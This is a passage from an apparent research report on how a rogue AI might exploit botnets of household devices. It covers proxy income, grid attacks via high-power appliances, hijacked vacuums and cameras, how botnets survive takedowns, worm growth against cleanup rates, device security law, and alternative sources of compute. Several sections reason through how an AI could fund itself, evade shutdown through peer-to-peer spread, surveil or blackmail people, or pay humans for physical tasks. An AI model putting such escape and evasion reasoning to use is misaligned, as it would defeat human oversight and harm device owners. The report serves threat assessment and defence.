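The higher figure is probably too optimistic for a fleet of that size. Brundage told iTnews (*AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*) that proxy prices had been falling, largely because networks that rely on botnets had added so much supply. Two million more devices would push prices down further. Income also depends on where the devices are. The United States brings GreedyRat more money than any other country, although it accounts for just 4.2% of the network's domain lookups, which are a rough guide to device location.

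A rogue AI would have some advantages in this business, because it could deal with customers and manage thousands of accounts around the clock without a salary. It would also have no reason to spend the profits on itself, so it could put all of its income into computing power, and even GreedyRat's $70,000 a month would rent some accelerators. By contrast, the man accused of running 911 S5 bought a Ferrari, a Rolls-Royce and 21 properties, according to the indictment, and the authorities seized about $30 million of his assets.

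But an AI running such a network would depend on other people at every step. 911 S5 needed about 150 dedicated servers, roughly half of them leased from American companies. GreedyRat's operator needs the bandwidth companies to keep paying its accounts, and XLab tracked eight of those accounts for four months. The operator also needs to reach the infected devices, and lost control of them for a time when XLab and its partners took over one of GreedyRat's main domains on 9 November. The operator takes most of the earnings in bitcoin, so an AI in the same business might not need a bank account, but it would still have to find someone who sold computing power for bitcoin.

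Payments also leave records. Investigators linked the alleged operator of Kimwolf to the botnet partly through transaction records and online accounts. If a rogue AI ran a botnet, there would be nobody to arrest, but the same kinds of records could lead investigators to the servers it was paying for.

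## What infected devices could do in the physical world

Household devices include heaters, locks and robot vacuums, so an AI that took over many of them might gain some control over physical things. The botnets that criminals have built offer very little such control, because they consist mostly of TV boxes, cameras and routers, hardly any of which can move anything.

### What household devices can sense and move

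The power figures for air conditioners, space heaters and water heaters in the table below come from *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018). The others are rough typical values.

| Device | What it can sense or do | Power | Common in Mirai, Aisuru or Kimwolf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV box | Shows pictures and plays sound | 5 W | Yes |
| Router | Nothing physical | 10 W | Yes |
| Camera | Sees and often hears | 5 W | Yes |
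| Door lock | Locks and unlocks a door | Under 1 W | No |
| Robot vacuum | Moves across floors, often with a camera | 50 W | No |
| Air conditioner or space heater | Cools or heats a room | 1,000–1,500 W | No |
| Water heater | Heats water | 5,000 W | No |
| Car charger | Charges a car | 7,000 W | No |
| Solar inverter | Feeds power from solar panels to the home and grid | 5,000 W (supplied) | No |

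The devices that botnets control in large numbers use very little electricity. If a TV box draws 5 watts, two million of them draw 10 megawatts, the same as 2,000 electric water heaters. Switching off all the boxes at once would make no noticeable difference to a national power grid, even if they were all in the same country.

Soltan and colleagues cite research in which people took control of other devices, from cameras to locks. But a hijacked lock is mainly useful to a burglar at the door, so an AI that unlocked 10,000 homes would still need people to enter them.

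### The case that appliances could black out a grid

The most serious physical threat researchers have proposed is to the electricity supply. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand balanced at every moment, and they plan on the assumption that millions of customers will behave much as they did on similar days in the past. Soltan and colleagues at Princeton University argued that someone who controlled enough high-power appliances could undermine that assumption by switching them all on or off at the same time. The attacker would not have to break into the power company's systems, which are usually much better protected than household appliances.

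Researchers simulated five ways an attacker could use hijacked appliances to disrupt a power grid, using a small model of the western North American grid and a detailed model of Poland's. In each case they assumed that the attacker already controlled many air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances in the area the grid serves, and some versions required hundreds of thousands. They found that the attacker could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. The attacker could also force the grid operator to buy expensive reserve power, which would profit the companies that sell it.

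Soltan and colleagues argued that a fleet of this size was realistic because Mirai had captured about 600,000 devices within a few months. They also estimated how much electrical demand an attacker might control through smart thermostats, which about 17.5 million North American homes were expected to have in 2018. If each thermostat controlled two 1,000-watt air conditioners, the total would be 35 gigawatts, or about 7% of peak winter demand in the United States.

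Neither comparison is very persuasive. Mirai's success with cameras and routers is weak evidence of how many water heaters its operators could have taken over. The thermostat estimate depends on one attacker controlling every smart thermostat on the continent. Soltan and colleagues also acknowledged that all the appliances would have to be within one power system, which is much harder to achieve than collecting the same number worldwide. Kimwolf's devices, for example, were spread across many countries.

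### The reply, and why the two studies disagree

A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the attacks on a model of a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 connection points. The simulation included the equipment and procedures that protect a grid when something goes wrong. One of the most important, controlled load shedding, automatically cuts off selected groups of customers, but not hospitals, so that everyone else keeps their power.

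None of the original attacks caused a blackout in this model, so Huang and colleagues devised stronger ones. In the most extreme tests, the attacker controlled several times as many air conditioners as Kimwolf had devices in total. Some of these attacks split the grid into separate islands or triggered load shedding, and one disconnected some generators, but the grid as a whole kept running. The researchers concluded that it would be "very difficult" to black out the whole system, or even a large part of it.

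The two teams disagree mainly about what happens after the initial shock. Soltan and colleagues studied the immediate effect on generators and the overloading of power lines in separate models, so a protective measure that would have acted at the start could not prevent the line failures that followed. Huang and colleagues simulated both stages in the same model, with each protective device acting when it would in reality. Soltan and colleagues had warned that they had not fully considered existing protections and that their chains of failures might be only the worst case.

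The condition of the grid before the attack also matters. Operators normally have to run a grid so that it can lose any single component, such as a power station or a major line, and still supply its customers. Huang and colleagues were surprised that a small rise in demand had blacked out most of the Polish model, and suggested that the model did not meet this standard to begin with. Soltan and colleagues' own results fit that explanation. The change in demand that caused severe power cuts in their 2008 version of the Polish grid caused none in their 2004 version.

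Huang and colleagues' finding is more convincing for a grid whose operators follow the rules, because their model includes more of what a real grid would do. However, the model assumes that operators follow those rules and that the protections work. The researchers noted that some past blackouts happened because a protective device had been set up incorrectly and the operator wrongly believed its grid was secure. They also considered only appliances spread evenly across the grid. Load shedding is far better than a general blackout, but the people it disconnects still lose power.

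### What more recent work adds

*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) used a model of Great Britain's grid released by the country's electricity system operator. Total demand in the model is about 40 gigawatts, or 4,000 times what two million TV boxes would draw. Like Soltan and colleagues, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already captured the appliances. They found that large batteries, which can respond quickly to a sudden imbalance, let the modelled grid withstand larger attacks. The basic model dates from 2013, and the researchers added the batteries themselves, so the result is better evidence that batteries help than of how safe the British grid is today.

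A less reassuring Swedish study, *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025), examined equipment that companies can turn up or down remotely to help balance the grid, such as heat pumps, car chargers and batteries. It concluded that an attacker would need to control a great deal of power, but that Sweden might already have enough of this equipment for an attack to disrupt the grid nationally. It also raised the concern that grids are becoming more sensitive. The heavy spinning machinery in traditional power stations slows any change in the balance between supply and demand, and most wind and solar power does not provide this buffer.

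Much of that equipment isn't in homes. According to a forecast that Myrén and colleagues cite, hydrogen production will account for more than half of Sweden's flexible capacity in 2030, and heat pumps and car charging together for less than a quarter. An attacker who wanted the largest effect would therefore have reason to target equipment outside homes. The list also includes large batteries, which protected the simulated British grid but could become a danger if an attacker controlled them.

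Real accidents suggest that a well-run grid can withstand a severe shock. Myrén and colleagues describe how Sweden suddenly lost several generators, including two nuclear reactors, in April 2023. The grid operator restored the balance within minutes without using all of its backup measures, and concluded that the system had stayed within its limits. Unlike an accident, an attacker might try again or change methods, but the incident is still some evidence that grids are not on the edge of collapse.

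*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes the original demonstration of such attacks as conceptual, and warns that the spread of car chargers and other powerful connected equipment is increasing exposure to them. The published evidence still comes largely from simulations. In a real attack in December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but they did it through the control systems of three electricity companies. An AI that could do the same would not need household devices to cut off power.

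### Manufacturers' clouds as a single point of control

Owners usually control internet-connected appliances with a phone app, which sends commands through servers run by the manufacturer or another company. An attacker who controlled those servers might be able to command every product connected to them, without capturing each one separately. Myrén and colleagues make the same point about aggregators, the companies that manage equipment in many homes and businesses for the grid. An AI could gain access to heaters and chargers this way, even though no known botnet includes them in large numbers.

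Solar inverters have received the most political attention. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use, and its manufacturer can often connect to it remotely. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told the German broadcaster DW that every inverter maker has "something like a kill switch". These connections are normally there for safety or to help stabilise the grid, but security experts warned that hackers or a hostile state could use them to disrupt electricity supplies.

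Chinese companies make an estimated 80% of the world's inverters, according to Euronews. Reuters reported that Chinese-made inverters with a combined capacity of more than 200 gigawatts are connected to the grid in Europe. That is about five times the total demand in the British model. However, solar panels rarely all produce their maximum at once, and the figure presumably includes large solar farms as well as homes. A few manufacturers account for most of this capacity, so a failure at one of them could affect many sites.

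European governments have begun to respond. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology and security, said that dependence on so few suppliers could "pose a significant security risk", according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Lithuania has banned remote access from China to the systems that manage solar, wind and storage sites. In April 2026 the Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from high-risk countries. S&P Global reported that the rule would take effect in November for grid-connected projects and the following April for off-grid ones. The rule does not affect equipment already installed, and presumably has little effect on panels that households buy with their own money.

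The manufacturers' access to inverters is real and mostly intentional, but these policies respond to possible misuse of it. CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* summarises the Commission's published concerns, such as that someone could interrupt generation or interfere with the grid. Some of the people raising concerns also have a commercial interest. Podewils speaks for European manufacturers, who would benefit if their Chinese rivals lost business. The lawmakers behind a leaked letter to the Commission wanted it to support European inverter makers as well as restrict risky ones.

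The European debate is largely about whether a government could order a manufacturer to misuse its access. A rogue AI could not give such an order and would have to break into the manufacturer's systems. PV Tech's *Lawmakers call for EU-wide Chinese inverter restrictions, decry ‘energy security risks’* reports that the lawmakers' letter raised that possibility, and it names intrusions into suppliers' cloud servers as one of the two main sources of risk. But an AI that could do this would be exploiting weaknesses in a large company's security, so the quality of the devices in people's homes would make little difference.

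The consequences of such access might also be modest in many places. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) reports simulations in which an attacker reached home energy equipment through its manufacturer and tried to raise or lower demand as far as possible. None of the attacks put the local grid into a problematic state. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers had earlier found these grid models to be unusually robust, and a local simulation cannot show the effects of a similar attack across a whole country.

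The evidence Maksud and Lakshminarayana cite on car chargers also comes from research, in which other teams studied security flaws in charging systems and simulated botnets of chargers. The British government takes the risk seriously enough to plan security rules for organisations that control large amounts of electricity demand, including car-charging firms. Regulating these firms makes sense if they control the chargers, since few owners could secure a charger themselves.

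### Strangers in control of robot vacuums

A single fault in a manufacturer's cloud can give one person access to thousands of robot vacuums. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his new DJI vacuum with a game controller, with help from an AI coding assistant. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and obtain floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it, and Tom's Hardware wrote that DJI fixed it within weeks.

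A fault at the American company SharkNinja potentially exposed far more machines. In July 2026 a security researcher found that about 674,000 Shark vacuums responded to a test command over 24 hours (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). That is more devices than Mirai held at its peak. The researcher had not taken control of all those vacuums, but the finding suggests that somebody could quickly assemble a large fleet through a single company.

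A rogue AI would probably lose control of a fleet of hijacked vacuums more easily than a botnet of TV boxes. SharkNinja fixed the fault on 20 July. *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "completely addressed" the problem. According to Tom's Hardware, a company can correct this kind of fault on its own servers, without updating any of the vacuums. The manufacturer's cloud therefore also gives it one place to fix the whole fleet. Nobody can do the same for TV boxes, which come from dozens of obscure brands.

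The DJI and Shark cases demonstrated access but did not show that anyone was harmed. In May 2024, though, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, saw that someone was using his vacuum's camera and remote control. After he changed his password and restarted the machine, a voice began shouting racial slurs through it in front of his family, according to Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets*. Another vacuum chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles.

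Hackers took over at least three Ecovacs robot vacuums within about a week, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, but nobody has established the total. The incidents were frightening, especially for families with children. However, the hackers could only see, hear, speak and move around the floor through the vacuums, and one owner, in El Paso, Texas, ended the attack by unplugging the device.

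### What captured cameras have given criminals

Hacked cameras have caused the best-documented harm. In late November 2025, South Korean police announced that four people, working separately, had broken into about 120,000 cameras in homes, businesses, hospitals and saunas. Two of them sold sexually exploitative videos made from the footage to a foreign website, and some of the material police investigated involved children. Police could not say how many victims there were, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025).

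The crime did terrible damage but made fairly little money. According to Yoon (2025), *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content*, the two sellers broke into 63,000 and 70,000 cameras and made 53 million won (about $36,000) between them. That is about 27 cents per camera over the whole operation, whereas GreedyRat's operator made an estimated 16 to 70 cents per TV box every month. An AI that wanted income would do better to sell its cameras' internet connections than their footage.

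An AI might still find surveillance more useful than these criminals did. If 120,000 cameras recorded all day, they would produce 2.88 million hours of video, and watching it all would take 360,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The South Korean suspects can have watched only a tiny part of the video available to them. An AI could search much more of it for conversations, faces or passwords on a screen. But it would need servers to do this, and sending them all the video would make the intrusion much more conspicuous.

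A random fleet of infected devices is also a poor way to watch a particular person. If an AI controlled 300,000 home cameras scattered at random among the world's roughly two billion homes, it would reach about one home in 7,000. To spy on the engineers trying to shut it down, it would probably have to target devices in their homes or offices.

Places are a more practical target than individuals, because many cameras may overlook the same area. The Star reports that groups backed by Iran have tried to spy on Israel through private security cameras, which led the Israeli authorities to advise residents to change passwords and update their software. A rogue AI could similarly benefit, in some circumstances, from seeing who was entering a building, but this would not let it stop anyone from entering.

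An AI that spied on people through their household devices could blackmail them into doing physical tasks that the devices can't do. This is risky for an AI that needs to stay hidden, because any victim might go to the police. It also isn't clearly better than paying people. An AI that earned money from the infected devices' internet connections could hire someone for an ordinary-looking job, and the worker would have much less reason to report it.

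### Disruption without useful work

Switching things off is much easier than building or maintaining them. To survive for long without human help, an AI would need to replace broken computers, repair cables, keep the power on and obtain new chips. Household devices can do almost none of this, and controlling more heaters, for example, would not help an AI replace a failed disk in a data centre.

Even the most mobile household device is physically very limited. DJI's latest vacuum has a swinging arm for mopping under furniture and can climb ledges up to 8.5 centimetres high, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. But it has no hand, and it cannot leave a home when the front door is closed.

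Causing a blackout could work against the AI. TV boxes, cameras and home routers stop working when the power fails, so the AI would lose much of its fleet in the affected area, and the cover and income that came with it. Load shedding would have a similar but smaller effect, since it would disconnect some of the captured appliances. Data centres usually have backup generators, so the people trying to stop the AI might keep their computers running while its household devices had no power.

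In some situations, disruption may be all an AI needs. A power cut at the right moment could delay an investigation, and a credible threat to cause one might win concessions from a government. But the AI would first have to take control of many high-wattage appliances in one region, which no known botnet has done, and the better simulations suggest that any power cuts would probably be limited.

Household robots with working hands could change this assessment. Tesla, Figure and 1X are all trying to sell humanoid robots that do chores, and if millions of homes bought them, a fault like DJI's might let an AI control many of them at once. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum, thinks this is a long way off. He has called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid robots "pure fantasy thinking" and argues that today's machines will not learn to be dexterous, however much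 investors spend on training them. Lichtenberg says it is unclear whether Brooks would say the same of a robot that a person or an AI agent controlled remotely. Such a robot would also start out in a home, far from the servers that an AI would most want to maintain.

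## How long infected fleets survive clean-up and takedown

A rogue AI could use a fleet only while it controlled the devices. Botnet operators lose individual devices all the time, and since 2023 several of the largest fleets have collapsed or lost their operators. But very few takedowns cleaned the devices, and other criminals have often captured them again.

### Why infections are easy to remove but keep coming back

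Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off and on again removed it. But the device kept the factory password that had let Mirai in, and other infected devices were still searching for victims, so it could be infected again. A restart can also undo part of a repair. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the KV Botnet's software from hundreds of American routers and temporarily blocked its return. The Justice Department warned that restarting a router would remove this protection.

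Reinfection may be less certain than this suggests. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose devices had Mirai. In the researchers' laboratory, Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices within minutes. But only 5% of the customers who got rid of an infection were reinfected within five months. The researchers considered several explanations for the difference but found none satisfactory.

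Newer malware for TV boxes often survives a restart, but its operators can still lose the boxes to other criminals. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) describes a botnet that researchers at Nokia reported on 18 March 2026. It had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and was aggressively removing competing malware from them, though the boxes themselves stayed infected. A rogue AI would have to defend its devices from the same rivals, who could presumably easily notice a language model that filled most of a box's memory.

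### Products sold already infected

Some products are infected at the factory or in the supply chain, and BadBox 2.0 is the largest known example. The original BadBox came to light in late 2022, according to The Hacker News (2025). BadBox 2.0 devices included tablets, streaming boxes and digital projectors, all made in mainland China. Red Hot Cyber reports that investigators had cut 500,000 of them off from the operators' servers by March 2025. The FBI later found that the network was growing again because people kept buying infected products and plugging them in.

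The size of this setback is unclear. Human Security, which helped investigate BadBox 2.0, counted more than 1 million affected devices, while Google put the number above 10 million, as PC Gamer noted. The 500,000 devices were therefore up to half of the network by Human Security's count and about 5% by Google's.

In July 2025 Google sued the unnamed operators in New York and set Play Protect, Android's built-in malware filter, to block BadBox apps automatically. But Google pointed out that the infected devices ran a free version of Android without Google's security protections, so the filter presumably did more to protect phones and certified televisions than to clean devices already in the botnet.

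A more recent case shows that the manufacturer itself may be the criminal. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, deliberately built a back door into its products and sold access to criminals. The resulting botnet contained more than 1.3 million boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google had required Videostrong, like all makers of Android devices, to pass security tests, but the company evaded them. The same malware also turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and equipment for remote healthcare.

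Google and its partners took down the servers behind XCPE in late October. They also targeted the servers of Videostrong's criminal customers, who had infected other devices by other means. Google expects this to cut off at least 10 million more devices. Benjamin Brundage of Synthient told Krebs on Security that the operation was probably the largest yet against TV boxes with built-in back doors.

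A fleet of this kind doesn't need to spread, because every sale adds a device. A rogue AI might buy access to such a fleet, as Videostrong's customers did. But it would then depend on a company whose products, servers and business partners are known, so courts and companies like Google would know where to intervene.

### What the takedowns of 2026 achieved

Kimwolf, which had about two million devices at its height, weakened in several stages. Lumen began blocking its command servers in October 2025, and Akamai (2026) joined a similar effort late that year. In February 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) found a new version of the malware, which the developers had changed in direct response to takedown attempts in December.

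Residential proxy services, whose weaknesses Kimwolf had used to spread, did more damage to the botnet by fixing their networks. Dozens did so after Synthient published its research in January. Krebs on Security reports that this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks were far easier for network operators to handle.

On 19 March, American authorities seized domains and virtual servers used by the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department said the aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent new infections and limit future attacks. It did not say how many devices were cleaned or still infected, and no reliable public count exists. Seizing a server does not change the software on a TV box, so most of the devices probably stayed infected, or at least as easy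 to infect as before.

The effect on attacks is also hard to measure. Cloudflare counted 219 attacks above 1 terabit a second in the last quarter of 2025, then 130, 805 and 251 in the first three quarters of 2026. The March operation came 12 days before the first quarter ended, so it did not cause most of the fall to 130. Cloudflare (2026) found that attackers had largely moved from botnet floods to reflection attacks, in which they bounce traffic off other people's servers, by the time the count reached 805. Many of those 805 attacks may therefore have involved few household devices, so the jump reported in SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) may not mean that the operation failed.

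Other companies saw different results. Link11, a German DDoS protection company, counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, though the strongest were more intense than ever (Woollacott, 2026, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*). In a statement published in June, StormWall, another DDoS protection company, reported no improvement in Russia (CNews, 2026, *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками*). Each company mainly sees attacks on its own customers, so all of these findings could be right.

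Nokia had reported one successor, a new botnet of TV boxes, the day before the operation. In August researchers described another, Evooo1Bot, which builds on Mirai and turns infected devices into proxies (Poireault, 2026). Attacks that Cloudflare classified as Mirai peaked that month at 46.5% of the attack data it blocked. Enforcement also continued, and in July the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, whose proxy service drew on the Popa botnet (Krebs on Security, 2026).

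Takedowns therefore hurt operators much more than they reduce the supply of infected devices. This helps if the operator is a rogue AI, because devices that stay infected after the AI is gone are only a nuisance.

### Botnets without command servers

These operations worked by taking over or blocking servers. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI copying itself from device to device would have "no centralized point to shut off". Several older botnets also had no command servers, because they were peer-to-peer, meaning the infected machines passed instructions to one another. They lasted a long time, but most had a different weakness.

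Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows PCs from late 2008, originally checked web addresses that changed every day for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked those addresses, and later versions could also pass files directly between machines. The coalition largely kept Conficker's creators from using the network, but it could not clean the PCs. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, although the worm's creators had abandoned them. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

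Hajime appeared in 2016 and competed with Mirai for household devices. Its unidentified author is not known to have used it for an attack, and left a message on infected devices claiming to be protecting them. Estimates of its size ranged from tens of thousands of devices at one time to about 300,000. There is no public record of anyone taking it down. Hajime lasted by continually replacing the devices it lost. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime* (Herwig et al., 2019) found that devices joined and left it at a high rate.

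Mozi is the clearest case of a large peer-to-peer fleet of household devices that suddenly stopped working. It emerged in 2019 and infected more than 1.5 million devices, according to The Record. Chinese police arrested its developers in 2021, but it kept infecting thousands of devices a day for another two years, according to OODA Loop. Its activity then collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August.

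Researchers at the security company ESET found the cause in late September. Someone had sent the devices an update that shut down the original malware and removed most of its functions. The update carried a valid signature from the private key that Mozi's developers used to authenticate their commands. On its site WeLiveSecurity, ESET suggested that the developers had sent it, either by choice or because the Chinese police forced them to. The devices were then harmless, but the update's own software remained on them.

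The most recent test involved Sality, a botnet of PCs. It had been spreading since 2003, without command servers for much of that time, and more than 11 million internet addresses had some link to it over its lifetime, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. It still had over 15,000 machines on 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike and the authorities in several countries isolated them from the operator. Each machine kept a list of others to contact, and Sality could not check who was on it. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the company joined the network, removed the real members from these lists and inserted its own computers. Investigators had used similar methods against the botnets GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017.

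Sality has survived for 23 years, but a peer-to-peer AI would not necessarily last as long. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main program of the past eight years stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, too little to make it an urgent problem. Asghari and colleagues likewise suspected that some internet providers ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Kimwolf attracted far more attention, and its main servers were gone within about eight months of appearing. Governments would presumably treat a rogue AI as more urgent than any of these botnets.

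An AI might also lack the weaknesses that ended Mozi and Sality. There might be no key that let anyone command it, and it might be able to fix a flaw in its own communications, which Sality's operator could not do. Isolating an infected device would also achieve less. It stops a Sality machine from receiving new orders, but a device with a complete AI model on it could keep acting alone.

That last advantage depends on the model fitting on one device. In Anthropic's TV-box test, 15 boxes had to exchange data for every token, so cutting the connections between them would stop the model at once. A model small enough for a single box could keep running, but for now it probably couldn't do much.

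### How fast defenders would have to remove devices

Whether a self-spreading fleet grows depends on two rates. The infection rate is the average number of new devices that each infected device captures in a day. The removal rate is the share of infected devices that drop out in a day, whether because of a restart, a repair or a rival. If both stay constant, the fleet's doubling time is

ln 2 ÷ (infection rate − removal rate).

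An infected fleet shrinks when devices are removed faster than new ones are infected. Anthropic expects an AI worm's doubling time to be a matter of days. If it is four days, the infection rate exceeds the removal rate by 0.693 ÷ 4, or about 17% of the fleet a day, so removing a further 17% a day would stop the growth.

Defenders would have to keep cleaning devices, because a single operation that cleaned 90% of them would undo only 3.3 doublings, which the worm could make up in about 13 days. Police takedowns are usually single operations, months apart, so they would work poorly against a worm that can spread without its operator.

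The table below converts several observed clean-ups into daily rates and applies them to a worm that would otherwise double every four days. It assumes that the four-day figure does not already account for devices lost in these ways. For unwarned Mirai customers, it also assumes that infections disappeared over two weeks, the period Çetin and colleagues used for quarantined customers.

| Clean-up | Result | Removal per day | Effect on the worm |
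|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker over six years | From several million PCs to nearly 1 million | About 0.1% | Still doubles in 4 days |
| Mirai, end of November 2016 to late February 2017 | From 600,000 devices to 100,000 | At least 2% | Doubles in 4.5 days |
| Mirai customers with no warning | 58–74% of infections gone | 6–10% | Doubles in 6 to 9 days |
| Mirai customers in quarantine | 92% of infections gone in 14 days | 18% | Shrinks slowly |

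Only quarantine passes the threshold, and by a small margin. In quarantine, the provider restricted an infected customer's internet access and showed instructions for removing the malware. Sending an email instead made no measurable difference. The clean-up rate was surprisingly high among customers who got no warning, probably in large part because restarting a device removed the malware, so it would be lower for malware that survives restarts.

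Quarantining infected customers worked for one internet provider against Mirai, but stopping a global worm this way would be much harder. Providers would have to know which customers are infected, and quarantining millions of homes would cut many people off from work and emergency information. If only some countries quarantined infected homes, the worm would keep spreading in the others, and fleets like Kimwolf span many countries.

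Defenders may find it easier to reduce the infection rate than to clean up infected devices. In October 2025 Kimwolf quadrupled within days to about 800,000 active devices, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. If that took a week, its doubling time was 3.5 days, shorter than that of the worm in the table. No clean-up campaign came close to removing devices at that rate. But the proxy companies' repairs closed the main route by which Kimwolf reached new devices, without anyone having to visit homes.

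Growth also slows when easy targets run out. Chris Formosa of Lumen told CyberScoop that Kimwolf had reached "an untapped population of bots" that no other botnet could get to. A later worm, with fewer easy targets left, might quickly reach a few million devices and then stop growing. The removal rate would then determine how long it could hold them.

### What defenders could do without a central server

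Internet providers are in the best position to act, since all of a home's traffic passes through them. In December 2024 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told providers with more than 100,000 customers to redirect traffic from BadBox devices to a server it controlled. This cut up to 30,000 devices off from the criminals, and it worked because the devices contacted known addresses. To block a peer-to-peer AI, providers would instead have to recognise unusual traffic patterns.

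Copying a model between homes might be fairly easy to detect. Even at half a byte per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 GB, and each new copy has to be downloaded from somewhere. A typical GreedyRat device relays about 225 MB a month, so it would take almost five years to relay 13 GB. An internet provider could look for many homes receiving files of the same size from one another. Privacy rules and encryption would limit what the provider could see, but it could notice the volume without reading the contents.

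Remote fixes by manufacturers, such as SharkNinja's for its vacuums, would help least with TV boxes and with old routers that no longer get updates. The makers of TV boxes may be responsible for the malware, as Videostrong was.

Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm might download its model again from a public site instead of carrying it. The site's operators could then block the file or report a sudden rise in downloads by household devices. Removing the model would not affect copies already in circulation, and a worm that passed the weights from device to device would not need the site.

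Cleaning the devices would take much longer than stopping the AI. After the operation against the Sality malware, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers to identify infected machines and help notify their owners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. PC owners can run antivirus software, but most owners of an infected TV box would have to throw it away.

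### What device security law requires in December 2026

Britain's product security regime has applied since 29 April 2024. It bans default passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess, and requires manufacturers to provide a way to report flaws and to state how long they will issue security updates. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The password rule targets the weakness that Mirai exploited. However, the law sets no minimum period for updates and does not cover products already in people's homes.

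The United States has no comparable federal law for household devices in general. California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features since 2020. The federal Cyber Trust Mark, a label for products that meet security standards, is voluntary, and its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made consumer routers without an exemption, but previously approved models could stay on sale. The rule is based on where routers are made, which is at best a rough guide to how secure they are, and it does not cover TV boxes.

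The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must also meet security requirements throughout their design, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Importers and retailers will also have duties, which could make it harder to sell no-name TV boxes through ordinary shops. Enforcement against small overseas sellers will be difficult, though. The 2027 obligations begin about three months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a swarm might become able to build its botnet. They will not apply to most boxes sold before they begin.

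## What household devices add to servers, rented computing and stolen accounts

An AI skilled enough to capture and hold two million TV boxes could probably get better computers too. It could rent accelerators, take over somebody's cloud account, use AI servers left open to the internet, or infect PCs. All of these can run better models than TV boxes can, and faster. The boxes' main advantage is that hardly anyone can switch them off.

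### Five places to run a model

The table below uses the November 2026 median price for rented accelerators from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The last two columns are judgements, because nobody has measured how quickly defenders would find a rogue AI in each place.

| Source | Best model it could run | Cost to the AI | Who might notice | How defenders could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
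| Rented accelerators | The largest open-weight models | $3.92 an hour per H100 | The hosting company | Close the account |
| Hijacked cloud accounts | The same, or a company's own model through a stolen key | Nothing, as the victim pays | The provider, or the victim when the bill arrives | Lock the account or cancel the key |
| Exposed AI servers | Whatever each server can hold | Nothing, as the victim pays | The server's owner | Close off each server |
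| Infected PCs | About 27 billion parameters with a good gaming card, far fewer without | The effort of infecting them | The owner or antivirus software | Clean each PC |
| TV boxes | About a billion parameters each, or 26 billion across 15 boxes | The effort of infecting them | Possibly the internet provider, rarely the owner | Unplug each box, or block its traffic |

Renting is expensive but lets an AI run the most capable model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs nine H100s, which would cost about $35 an hour or $26,000 a month. H100s aren't always available, though. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists those without a fixed contract as sold out from February to April 2026. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings, but the status of many others was unknown.

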